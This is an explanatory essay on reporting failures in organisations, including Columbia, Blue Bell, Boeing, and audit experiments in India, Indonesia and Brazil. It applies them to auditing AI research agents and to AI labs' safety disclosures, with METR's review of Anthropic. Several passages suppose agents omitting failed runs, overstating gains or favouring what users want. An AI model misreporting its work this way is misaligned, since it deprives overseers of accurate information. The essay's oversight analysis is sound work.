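Psychologists call people's reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes a 1970 experiment in which Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether bad news alone was enough to cause it. They tried to rule out other influences, such as how the recipient had treated the messenger before, any relationship between the two, and obvious rewards or punishments for delivering the message. If bad news alone makes people hesitate, an employer who promises not to punish anyone will solve only part of the problem.

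At work, people who report bad news usually have more to lose. Keil, Im and Mähring (2007), in *Reporting bad news on software projects*, write that people are more reluctant to report bad news when doing so carries a personal risk, and that those who report it often lose face. The consequences of silence may matter too. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, designed an experiment that varied how much damage a project's failure would do if someone who knew about the trouble kept quiet. *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* (2009) adds that a climate of silence in an organisation affects whether people are willing to speak up.

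Even when someone speaks up, the decision-maker may not act. *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009) describes decision-makers who regard a warning as irrelevant, ignore or overrule it, and continue as before. This happens more often when they have an illusion of control or think their organisation is highly political. Software project auditors have also described their frustration at having warnings ignored, and some admit that they have kept quiet about a troubled project.

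### Which causes apply to AI agents

These studies all concern people. How far their explanations carry over to AI reporters is mostly a matter of inference:

| Reason for silence | AI agent that writes the report | Person who forwards it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | The agent has no job to lose, but its training may have rewarded claims of success over admissions of failure | Applies if the person's superiors blame the messenger |
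| Career | The agent has no career, though its developer wants it to look capable | Applies most to whoever proposed the project or chose the agent |
| Loyalty | There is little reason to expect loyalty to a team, but an agent may favour the result its user seems to want | The person may want to protect colleagues whose budget depends on the result |
| Losing face | Probably doesn't apply in the human sense | May be weaker if the person can blame the agent |

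An agent that leaves out a failed run can look just like a manager who is afraid to report one, but it needs a different remedy. Promising not to punish bad news may reassure a manager, but for an agent it probably matters more whether graders rewarded honest reports during training and whether the report template includes a direct question about failures.

Better agents would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a subagent finds a fault in the scoring code, and the top agent, the researcher and the director each have an 80% chance of passing the warning on. The board would then hear about it 51% of the time. If the top agent always passed it on, this would rise only to 64%, because the warning would still depend on two people.

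### The Columbia slide

In February 2003, the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers knew about the strike while the shuttle was still in orbit, and the Debris Assessment Team tried to estimate the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes what happened to the team's analysis.

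The team relied partly on Crater, a model for predicting damage from debris. The foam was 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for, so nobody could be confident in its predictions. The Boeing engineers who ran it had also recently taken over the job, and this was their first mission without guidance from the more experienced group in California.

The team presented its analysis in a formal briefing, using slides from Boeing. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism". "Conservatism" referred to the choice of test models and not to the predicted damage, but a manager could easily take the title to mean that the engineers had overestimated the damage to be safe. The slide divided 11 simple sentences among six levels of headings and bullet points, with important findings in the lower levels. Edward Tufte, an expert on the presentation of information, had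 posted the slides online with his criticisms, and the investigators cited his analysis in their report.

The title was misleadingly optimistic, whether or not anyone intended it. A manager could have checked every sentence against the engineers' work without noticing this. A better title would have been "The foam was far larger than anything our model covers, so we cannot rule out serious damage".

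The slide was one of several places where the warning got lost. According to the investigators, information tends to get "rolled-up", meaning shortened and simplified, as it rises through an organisation. Foam had hit one of the booster rockets on an earlier flight. At the safety review for the next flight, managers repeated old assessments of foam loss, and at the review for *Columbia*'s last flight, they didn't discuss that strike. After foam hit *Columbia*, the chair of the management team looked up the earlier argument for continuing to fly and called it "lousy".

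NASA's records made the pattern harder to see. One database included foam strikes only if someone had declared them "in-flight anomalies", so a search would have missed the rest. Another list covered 5,396 hazards, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the most serious ones. More than 36% of these waivers had gone at least ten years without a review. A research log could have the same faults if agents decide what counts as a failure, or if it contains so many warnings that nobody reads them.

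The Debris Assessment Team had also asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the images that might have proved it. The investigators thought this was backwards, because people who want to continue risky work should have to show that it is safe. A research director can make a similar mistake by refusing to pay for a new test until someone proves the first result wrong.

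### Three Delaware cases

Company directors also depend on summaries from the people below them, and courts sometimes decide whether the directors did enough to stay informed. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts have produced much of the law on this question.

In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court described directors' duty to make sure that their company has a reasonable system for bringing important information to them. Under later rulings, directors can breach this duty by making no real effort to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then knowingly failing to monitor it. A poor system alone does not make them liable, because the person suing must show bad faith. The *Caremark* court called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

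Two more recent cases survived the directors' requests to dismiss them before trial. At that stage, a judge has to accept the specific facts alleged in the complaint and draw reasonable inferences in favour of the person suing. The accounts below are therefore allegations that the courts found sufficient for the cases to continue, not facts established at trial.

Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, wrote the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion on Blue Bell, a large ice cream maker. In 2015, its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterial infection, and three people died. The company recalled everything it made and laid off over a third of its workers. A stockholder obtained the board's minutes and compared them with what managers already knew:

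| Date | What managers knew | What the board's minutes show |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | There had been five positive listeria tests in 2013, and an outside laboratory had just reported two more positive results | No discussion of listeria |
| April 2014 | There were more positive listeria tests, and three tests for other bacteria were far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations and "a good report" from an environmental regulator |
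| September 2014 | Positive listeria tests kept arriving, with ten in the year as a whole | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| February 19, 2015 | Texas officials had also found listeria in Blue Bell samples | No discussion of listeria |
| February 25, 2015 | The company had begun a limited recall two days earlier | The first discussion of the problem |

The board received reports, and the statements in them may all have been true. But managers included the good news and left out the bad. A director who read only the minutes would have had no reason to suspect this selective reporting.

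A lower court had dismissed the claim, noting that Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, government inspections and outside audits, and that managers regularly told the board about operations. It thought the stockholder was complaining that the monitoring had worked badly, not that there was none. The Supreme Court reversed the decision because nothing required managers to tell the board what they learned through these arrangements. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to pass on key safety reports. Strine called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made little except ice cream.

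*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) concerned similar claims about a much larger company. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. In both crashes, new software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had not explained the software well enough to pilots and regulators.

The stockholders alleged that none of the five standing committees on Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general and received regular compliance reports. Yet it allegedly never mentioned "safety" in its work on the 737 MAX, from the aircraft's development until regulators grounded it in 2019. A former director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

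Zurn found that the stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure: that the directors had no reporting system for aircraft safety, and that they ignored a warning sign. She dismissed a separate claim about the chief executive's retirement and pay. JD Supra reports that the case later settled for $237.5 million. The settlement suggests that the parties took the claims seriously, but it doesn't prove them.

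In both cases, the main question was whether the board had its own way of hearing about safety problems. An AI company's board could face the same question about research agents. Even if its staff kept complete logs and ran daily checks, the board might hear only what the head of research chose to mention.

### Why a stricter board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) shows why responding to these cases by questioning managers more aggressively can backfire. In its model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but also gives the board more reason to interfere.

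Suppose a chief executive who tells the board about a problem gets advice worth 3 units, but loses 10 units if the board overrules the plan. A friendly board would overrule it 20% of the time, for an expected loss of 2 units, so the chief executive tells the board about the problem. A stricter board would overrule it 40% of the time, for an expected loss of 4 units, so the chief executive says nothing. As a result, the friendly board stops one bad plan in five, and the stricter board stops none.

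In this example, the chief executive stops sharing information once the chance of interference exceeds 30%. A board that is naturally stricter might do better by promising to monitor less. An early draft of the paper reaches this conclusion more generally, and Adams wrote in *Is a friendly board a better board?* (2006) that "friendly boards may be optimal".

Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014) found in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* that some software teams thought their auditors' scrutiny was unfair and became defensive in their reports. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and looked harder, which made the teams more defensive. The researchers saw this cycle in only some projects, so auditing doesn't inevitably cause it.

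The model and the Delaware cases conflict less than they seem to. Adams and Ferreira assume that the chief executive decides what the board learns, but if a laboratory sends its test results directly to the board, the chief executive cannot withhold them. A board could therefore insist on automatic reports about food safety or aircraft faults and still be friendly when a manager brings up a difficult decision.

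The same division could work for AI research. The director could take the number of failed runs directly from the log and treat it as information instead of a reason to criticise anyone. The agents' doubts about a method are harder to get this way, because they may appear only if the agent or the researcher volunteers them. The researcher is probably more likely than the agent to behave like the chief executive in the model, since being overruled by the director may not matter to an agent. But agents trained on the director's reactions could learn to behave the same way.

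### Safeguards the cases support

One remedy is to cover the most serious risks in every report, even when there is nothing new to say. Blue Bell's managers could leave listeria out because the board didn't expect to hear about it. If every report has to state the number of positive tests, a missing number is a warning. In Dye's model, silence protects reporters because the reader doesn't know whether any evidence exists, and requiring the number removes that uncertainty.

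For the hypothetical research project, a standing item might read: "Faults found in the scoring code since the last review: none. Last independent check: week 10." The date matters because "none" could otherwise mean that nobody looked. The list should be short, or it could become as unmanageable as NASA's list of hazards. The principal should choose the items, since a reporter might leave out the risk that is hardest to discuss.

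The board also needs a channel that bypasses management. In the earlier example, the board heard about the fault 51% of the time. A separate channel that works only half the time would raise this to about 76%, if the two channels fail for different reasons. An engineer who reports to the board but can see only what the researcher provides would add much less.

Independence depends on money and authority as well as on who receives the report. After the *Challenger* shuttle disaster in 1986, NASA created a safety office at its headquarters. But the safety offices at its centres still got most of their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this problem had persisted. In 2002, a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" that NASA would need for a launch. A company could pay for checks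 of its AI research from a separate budget and require the checker's approval before a large new commitment.

Finally, the board should record its questions and follow them up. Weil Gotshal (2021), a law firm, concluded from the Boeing ruling that boards should document their oversight of safety, partly because stockholders can demand to see the records. But records made mainly for a future lawsuit, such as a note that "the board discussed safety", may be of little practical use beyond protecting the directors.

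A more useful record would include each question, who must answer it and by when. When Blue Bell's board heard that an audit "went well", for example, a director could have asked to see the findings and the latest test results. In the research project, the director might ask in week 4 why the agents had excluded 30 runs, and the next report would have to begin with the answer. The record also makes the deaf effect easier to detect, because readers can see which warnings the director received and what happened next. Software should carry the open questions forward, since an agent that starts a new session may not remember them.

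### The trouble with studying only failures

The evidence for these safeguards comes mostly from disasters. Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021), in *Boeing*, describe the ruling as one of a series that followed a "corporate trauma" over product safety. Courts rarely examine the minutes of boards whose companies had no such trauma. Suppose 90% of companies with a deadly safety failure had no safety committee. If 90% of similar companies without a failure also had no committee, the committees would have made no difference. Zurn's account contrasts Boeing with many other aviation companies but doesn't measure whether their arrangements prevented accidents.

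Some companies with reporting systems also failed badly. Strine cites a case against General Motors over customer injuries and deaths. The court dismissed the claim because the board had a system for learning about risk, even though the stockholders thought it should have been better. In another case, a bank paid $50 million in fines despite its board's considerable efforts to ensure compliance. The legal test is whether directors tried in good faith, so a system can satisfy a court and still miss serious problems.

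Hindsight can also make a warning look clearer than it was. Tufte blamed the engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch for not presenting the danger more convincingly. A lecture from the Online Ethics Center (1996) disputes this. It accuses Tufte of misrepresenting the case, and it examines what the engineers knew and were trying to prove. Someone who knows the shuttle exploded can pick out the graph that would have predicted it, but the engineers had to decide what to show before they knew the outcome.

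The same problem would affect a director who reviewed only failed AI projects. The director might see unexplained gaps in most of their logs and conclude that such gaps predict failure, even if they were just as common in successful projects. To check, the director would need some successful projects to be examined in the same way, preferably chosen at random and reviewed by someone who doesn't know how they turned out.

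## What audit experiments and audit practice show

Field experiments test the effect of oversight better than case studies of failed companies do, because researchers choose at random who will face stricter audits and then compare the groups. Case studies can't show whether better oversight would have prevented the failures. Researchers have run such experiments on factory pollution in India, road building in Indonesia and local government in Brazil.

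### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Of 473 plants, they randomly assigned about half to a system with four changes:

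- The researchers, not the plant, chose the auditor, and they did so at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

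Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but backchecks found 59% of plants above it. Careless measurement alone would not explain why 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the backchecks.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better firms. Plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings and falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% are capped.

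The sample was too small to show how much each change contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this was not a randomised comparison. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, backchecks do little if a plant can still hire an auditor known to be lenient. A company that reruns a fifth of its agents' experiments but lets the project team choose the auditor therefore shouldn't expect an 80% improvement.

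The reform did not solve the problem of missing reports. Roughly 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, and the researchers suspect that some of the worst polluters were among them.

### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. A village normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken told randomly chosen groups of villages that they would certainly be audited and that the auditors would read the findings aloud at a village meeting.

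Engineers estimated how much money went missing by digging samples from the finished roads, measuring the sand, rock and gravel, and checking local prices and wages. Olken also had four short test roads built to see how much material is lost during honest construction. About 28% of reported spending was missing in villages that were not promised an audit, compared with 19% in villages that were. Most of his estimates of the reduction were about eight percentage points, but one version of the analysis found a reduction of 4.8 points, which could be due to chance.

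The engineers took their measurements before the final audits. Villages that had already had one audit did no better than those still waiting, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors demanded. But the threat combined a guaranteed inspection, possible official penalties and public embarrassment, and the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The effect was largest where the village head faced an election within two years, which suggests that embarrassment mattered. The chance of an audit also rose from 4% to 100%, so the result is weak evidence of what a 20% chance would have done.

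Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were certain to be audited. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts or an improperly kept ledger, and rarely proved theft. Project heads' relatives also became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, compared with other villagers, and the auditors did not check who was hired. A research team that expects an auditor to check its numbers might similarly exaggerate in its wording instead.

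Olken separately tried inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but this had little effect on average. A later paper also titled *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) found that involving villagers did substantially reduce missing money, but only where no audit was planned. People may stop checking when they think an auditor is doing it. A director who brings in an auditor should therefore make sure researchers keep reading their agents' work.

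### Municipal audits in Brazil

In *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (2018), Zamboni and Litschig tested a smaller increase in the chance of an audit. Brazil's federal audit agency randomly chose 120 municipalities and told their mayors by letter that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their annual risk of an audit from about 5% to 25%. The share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing fell by about ten percentage points. The experiment can't separate the effect of the higher risk from that of the letter itself, though the researchers think the letter alone mattered little. Officials may also have moved corruption to funds that the agency didn't audit or to a later year.

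The same increase in audit risk had no detectable effect on health services, even though patients reported absent doctors and closed clinics. Zamboni and Litschig suggest that breaking purchasing rules left a paper trail and could lead to fines or prison, while a health worker could dispute a patient's complaint and would at worst lose their job. Welfare payments didn't change either, but recipients were mostly following the rules already.

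An auditor can check a claim about a logged result against a record, as with a purchase. The auditor may not be able to use records to settle a claim about why a method works, which is more like a complaint about a clinic.

A past audit can also change behaviour. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared Brazilian municipalities that had already had a random audit with those facing their first. Those audited before had about 8% fewer corrupt irregularities, but not significantly less mismanagement. Fear of legal consequences seems to explain most of the difference. An audit may therefore do more to discourage deliberate overstatement than to prevent honest mistakes.

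### How a financial audit works

Accountants have long had to judge reports too large to check in full. In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. SEC (2010), a notice from the Securities and Exchange Commission, lists eight PCAOB standards on matters such as planning, materiality and the response to risk.

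An error is material if it is large or important enough to matter to the people relying on the accounts. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010) takes its definition from the US Supreme Court, which asks whether a reasonable investor would probably think the fact significantly changed the overall picture. For a research director, the test could be whether an error would change the decision. Suppose the director will fund a second phase if method 7 gains at least 2 points, and the report gives a gain of 2.3. Overstating the gain by 0.4 points would be material because the true gain would be only 1.9, while an error of 0.1 would be immaterial.

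The auditor then estimates where material errors are most likely and plans the work accordingly. If there is a 20% chance that the accounts contain such an error and a 25% chance that the audit would miss it, the risk of an undetected material error is 5%. The auditor has little control over the first probability but can reduce the second by checking more.

Some of these checks are tests of controls, which examine the company's own safeguards. If every large payment needs a second signature, the auditor picks some large payments and looks for the signatures. If the safeguard works, the auditor can check fewer payments in detail. The equivalent in an AI project would be to start a few test runs, crash one on purpose, and see whether all of them appear in the log. Without such a test, an auditor who compares a report with the log must assume the log is complete.

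At the end, the auditor gives one of four opinions:

| Opinion | Meaning for company accounts | Possible equivalent for a research report |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | The claims match the records, and the report omits nothing that would change the decision |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated problem | The report is sound, except that the auditor could not reproduce one secondary result |
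| Adverse | The accounts are materially misleading as a whole | The main gain comes from faulty scoring code |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to give an opinion | The log for weeks 3 to 5 is missing |

A qualified opinion is useful because it shows the reader which part of a report not to rely on. An auditor who can only pass or fail a report may pass one with a serious gap because the rest is good.

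An unqualified opinion provides only "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. The auditor has not checked every transaction and may miss a well-hidden fraud. The opinion also doesn't mean the company is well run or a good investment. Likewise, an unqualified opinion on a research report would not mean the method is worth another $144,000.

### Who checks the auditors

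Companies usually pay the auditors who examine them, as in Gujarat, and Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked differently. The United States addresses this conflict of interest partly by having the PCAOB inspect a selection of audits. The PCAOB records a serious deficiency when the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support the opinion.

Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that the combined rate of deficiencies found in PCAOB inspections of the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At two smaller firms, the 2025 rates were 33% and 34%. The PCAOB mostly selects audits it considers risky, so these figures don't describe all audits.

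An audit can be deficient even when the accounts are correct. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. The Center represents the audit industry, and a company can have errors that nobody has found. But the distinction is fair, because an auditor who approves a report without examining it has done a bad audit even if every claim in it is true.

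The improvement has attracted suspicion. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a commentary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, points out that the 2025 rate would have been about 17% if the earlier trend had continued. The PCAOB published a study of the previous year's improvement but did not explain this one. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB has also lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff. This doesn't prove that inspections became weaker, but a falling error rate is hard to interpret when inspectors may have changed how they look for errors. A company that audits its AI agents would have the same difficulty. It could include a few known errors in every round of audits and track how many the auditors find.

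### Checking a sample of the claims

Suppose that 6 of the 60 claims in the hypothetical report are wrong, and the director checks 10 at random. The probability that all 10 are correct is:

(54/60) × (53/59) × … × (45/51) ≈ 0.32

The director therefore has about a 68% chance of finding at least one wrong claim. The same calculation gives the chances for other samples:

| Claims checked | 1 wrong claim | 3 wrong claims | 6 wrong claims | 12 wrong claims |
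|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 23% | 42% | 69% |
| 10 | 17% | 43% | 68% | 91% |
| 20 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 30 | 50% | 88% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling can reveal that a report is generally careless, but it often misses a single bad claim. If the decision depends on five claims, the director should check all five and sample from the other 55. If six of those 55 are wrong, checking ten at random has a 72% chance of catching at least one error.

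A report can also contain many errors and still produce a clean sample. If all 10 sampled claims are correct, the report could still plausibly contain up to 14 wrong ones, since a report with 14 errors would pass this check about 5% of the time. A clean sample of 20 lowers that limit to six.

These figures apply only if the checker recognises every wrong claim they check. If they recognise a wrong claim only 70% of the time, the chance of catching at least one of six errors by checking a sample of 10 claims falls from 68% to 54%.

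Checking a sample of claims also can't reveal what the report leaves out. Accountants deal with this by checking the accounts against the records and the records against the accounts. The director could pick 10 runs from the log and look for each one in the report. If the report omits 30 of the 400 runs, a sample of 10 has about a 55% chance of including at least one of them. Software can easily compare the full log with the full list of runs in the report, so sampling is better saved for checks that need judgement.

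### Why the report must be final first

The 68% figure holds only if the reporter doesn't know which claims the director will check. A reporter who knew the 10 in advance could make sure those were correct and leave six errors among the other 50, and the director would find none of them. Much the same would happen if the reporter chose the sample, or could edit the report after seeing it.

The auditor should therefore proceed in this order:

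1. The reporter submits the final report, and software saves a copy of it and the log that the reporter cannot change.
2. The auditor numbers the claims. If the reporter did this, it could combine several doubtful claims under one number.
3. The auditor uses a random number generator to draw the sample, and keeps a record of the draw so that nobody can repeat it until a convenient sample appears.
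4. The reporter may explain a discrepancy, but any correction goes in a separate note and the original error still counts.

The director can announce the size of the sample in advance. In Gujarat, everyone knew there was a 20% chance of a backcheck, but not which readings the engineers would repeat. The ordinary audits were easier to manipulate because plants knew the dates and could clean up for the day.

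If the auditor finds an error in the sample, they should check whether the same cause affected other claims. A misread results file could make 15 claims wrong, and correcting only the one in the sample would leave 14 wrong.

### What carries over to AI research

AI projects are in some ways easier to audit than roads or factories. Olken's engineers had to dig up a road to estimate how much rock was in it, but software can record every experimental run as it happens. An auditor can repeat an experiment with the same code and data, while a backcheck in Gujarat measured a factory's pollution days after the original reading. Financial auditors are also using software more. SEC (2024) describes new PCAOB rules for technology-assisted analysis of electronic records.

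A rerun can differ from the original result by chance. In the hypothetical project, each measured gain has a standard error of 1 point, so the difference between an original result and an independent rerun has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If method 7 gained 2.3 points in the report and 0.9 in the rerun, chance could easily explain the gap. Over 16 independent pairs, the standard error of the average difference falls to about 0.35 points, so an auditor could detect that an agent typically overstates its gains by 0.7 points or more. Duflo and colleagues similarly based auditors' bonuses on their average accuracy, not on any one reading. If the agents chose to report those 16 results because they were high, the reruns should average somewhat lower even if the agents copied every number correctly.

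The lack of accepted standards is a bigger obstacle. A pollution auditor can compare each reading with a legal limit, and an accountant has rules about when a sale counts as income. AI researchers have few comparable rules about how many times to repeat a run, how much effort to spend improving the method they are comparing theirs with, or when they may exclude a result. An auditor can confirm that the agents excluded 30 runs, but may have no agreed basis for calling this wrong. The project's plan can supply some of the missing standards by settling these questions. The auditor can then check whether the agents followed the plan, but not whether the plan was good.

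AI agents may not care about penalties, so the effect sizes from India, Indonesia and Brazil are a poor guide to how much audits would change the agents' reports. Sampling finds existing errors equally well whether or not the agents care about penalties.

### Should a different model do the audit?

A company with thousands of claims to check will probably use an AI model as the auditor. If the same model wrote the report, it may repeat its mistakes in the audit. Suppose an auditor normally catches 80% of errors, but catches none of the 30% that result from a misunderstanding it shares with the reporter. It then catches 56% of errors overall, and asking it to check again won't catch the shared ones.

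A model from another developer may have different weaknesses and less bias towards the reporter's way of working. In tests by Dietz and colleagues, an outside model found many faults that the original model had missed in its own answers.

But the same study also shows why a different model isn't always better. When the researchers trained a separate reviewer from the original model, it caught 97%. A reviewer related to the reporter may be better at recognising what the reporter did, provided that its developers have trained it to report what it recognises. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same public text, and may share misconceptions about statistics or a popular benchmark. An outside model may also be less capable, and a company may be unwilling to show its unpublished research to a competitor's system.

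The director could test the choice by having someone insert 50 realistic errors into copies of old reports and seeing which ones each model misses. If each model misses 20% and their misses are unrelated, only about 4% of errors will get past both. If they miss the same errors, 20% will get past both, and the second model adds nothing. Inserted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so a person should also recheck a random sample of the claims that the models approved.

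Using a different model doesn't by itself make the audit independent. A project team that can choose among five models may pick the one that raises the fewest objections, much as factories in Gujarat could look for a lenient auditor. The director should therefore choose the model, its instructions and the files it receives. If several models do well at finding the inserted errors, the director can assign one to each project at random.

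## Reports on AI research to regulators and outside evaluators

Regulators and outside evaluators who doubt a report can rarely order an audit, choose the auditor or open the log, as a research director can. To them the whole AI company is the reporter, and they see only what the law requires it to disclose or what it agrees to show them.

### What companies must report

Three American states have passed laws that require large AI developers to report on safety. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have also agreed to voluntary deadlines under a White House accord. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

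| Law or agreement | Status | What companies must do | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and summarise any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally | Incidents within 15 days; summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses |
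| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit | Audits every year from 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed on September 29, 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor | Both by December 31, 2026; minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027 |

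California's summary of internal risks comes closest to a periodic report on AI-driven research, because it covers models that a company uses but hasn't released. It goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. The company also has a lot of control over what the summary contains, because the law requires a summary of "any assessment" the company makes, and a company that does little assessment won't have much to report.

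The incident deadlines are much shorter, but they run only from when the company discovers an incident. California's definition covers events such as an injury after a company loses control of a model. A new estimate of how much AI is speeding up the company's research would not count, although such an estimate was the main subject of the best-documented dispute so far about what an AI company told outsiders.

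### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company can meet this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is the pace without much help from AI, including the fastest sustained pace the company achieved before it had that help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic wrote this definition and decides whether its own research meets it.

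Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the public version of its 186-page August 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, an independent evaluator, also read a private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

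METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording, "less than 2," would also be true of 1.2, so public readers could not tell that Anthropic was at the edge of its own threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic had some reason for caution because it suspected that the estimate was too high, but it could have published the estimate along with that suspicion.

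METR and Anthropic disagreed less about the risk itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

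### What METR found

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

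Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The individual measures varied:

| Measure | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
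| The same index with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed-up | 12 times |

The staff estimate came from informal emoji polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The estimate also measures something different. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress.

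Cotra argues that models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each contributes half the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total rate of progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the company can't run experiments any faster, labour must speed up nine times, the square of three. Good ideas also get harder to find, so her rough estimate is ten times.

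A company could therefore choose to describe the same change as a speed-up of 2 or of 12. Outsiders can also draw conclusions that a single published number may not support. Anthropic stated that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The inference assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, which an outsider can't check, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him.

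### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether the assessment's findings depended on the redacted material. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. The redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

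Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he also called the details commercially sensitive. METR did not endorse this reasoning, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

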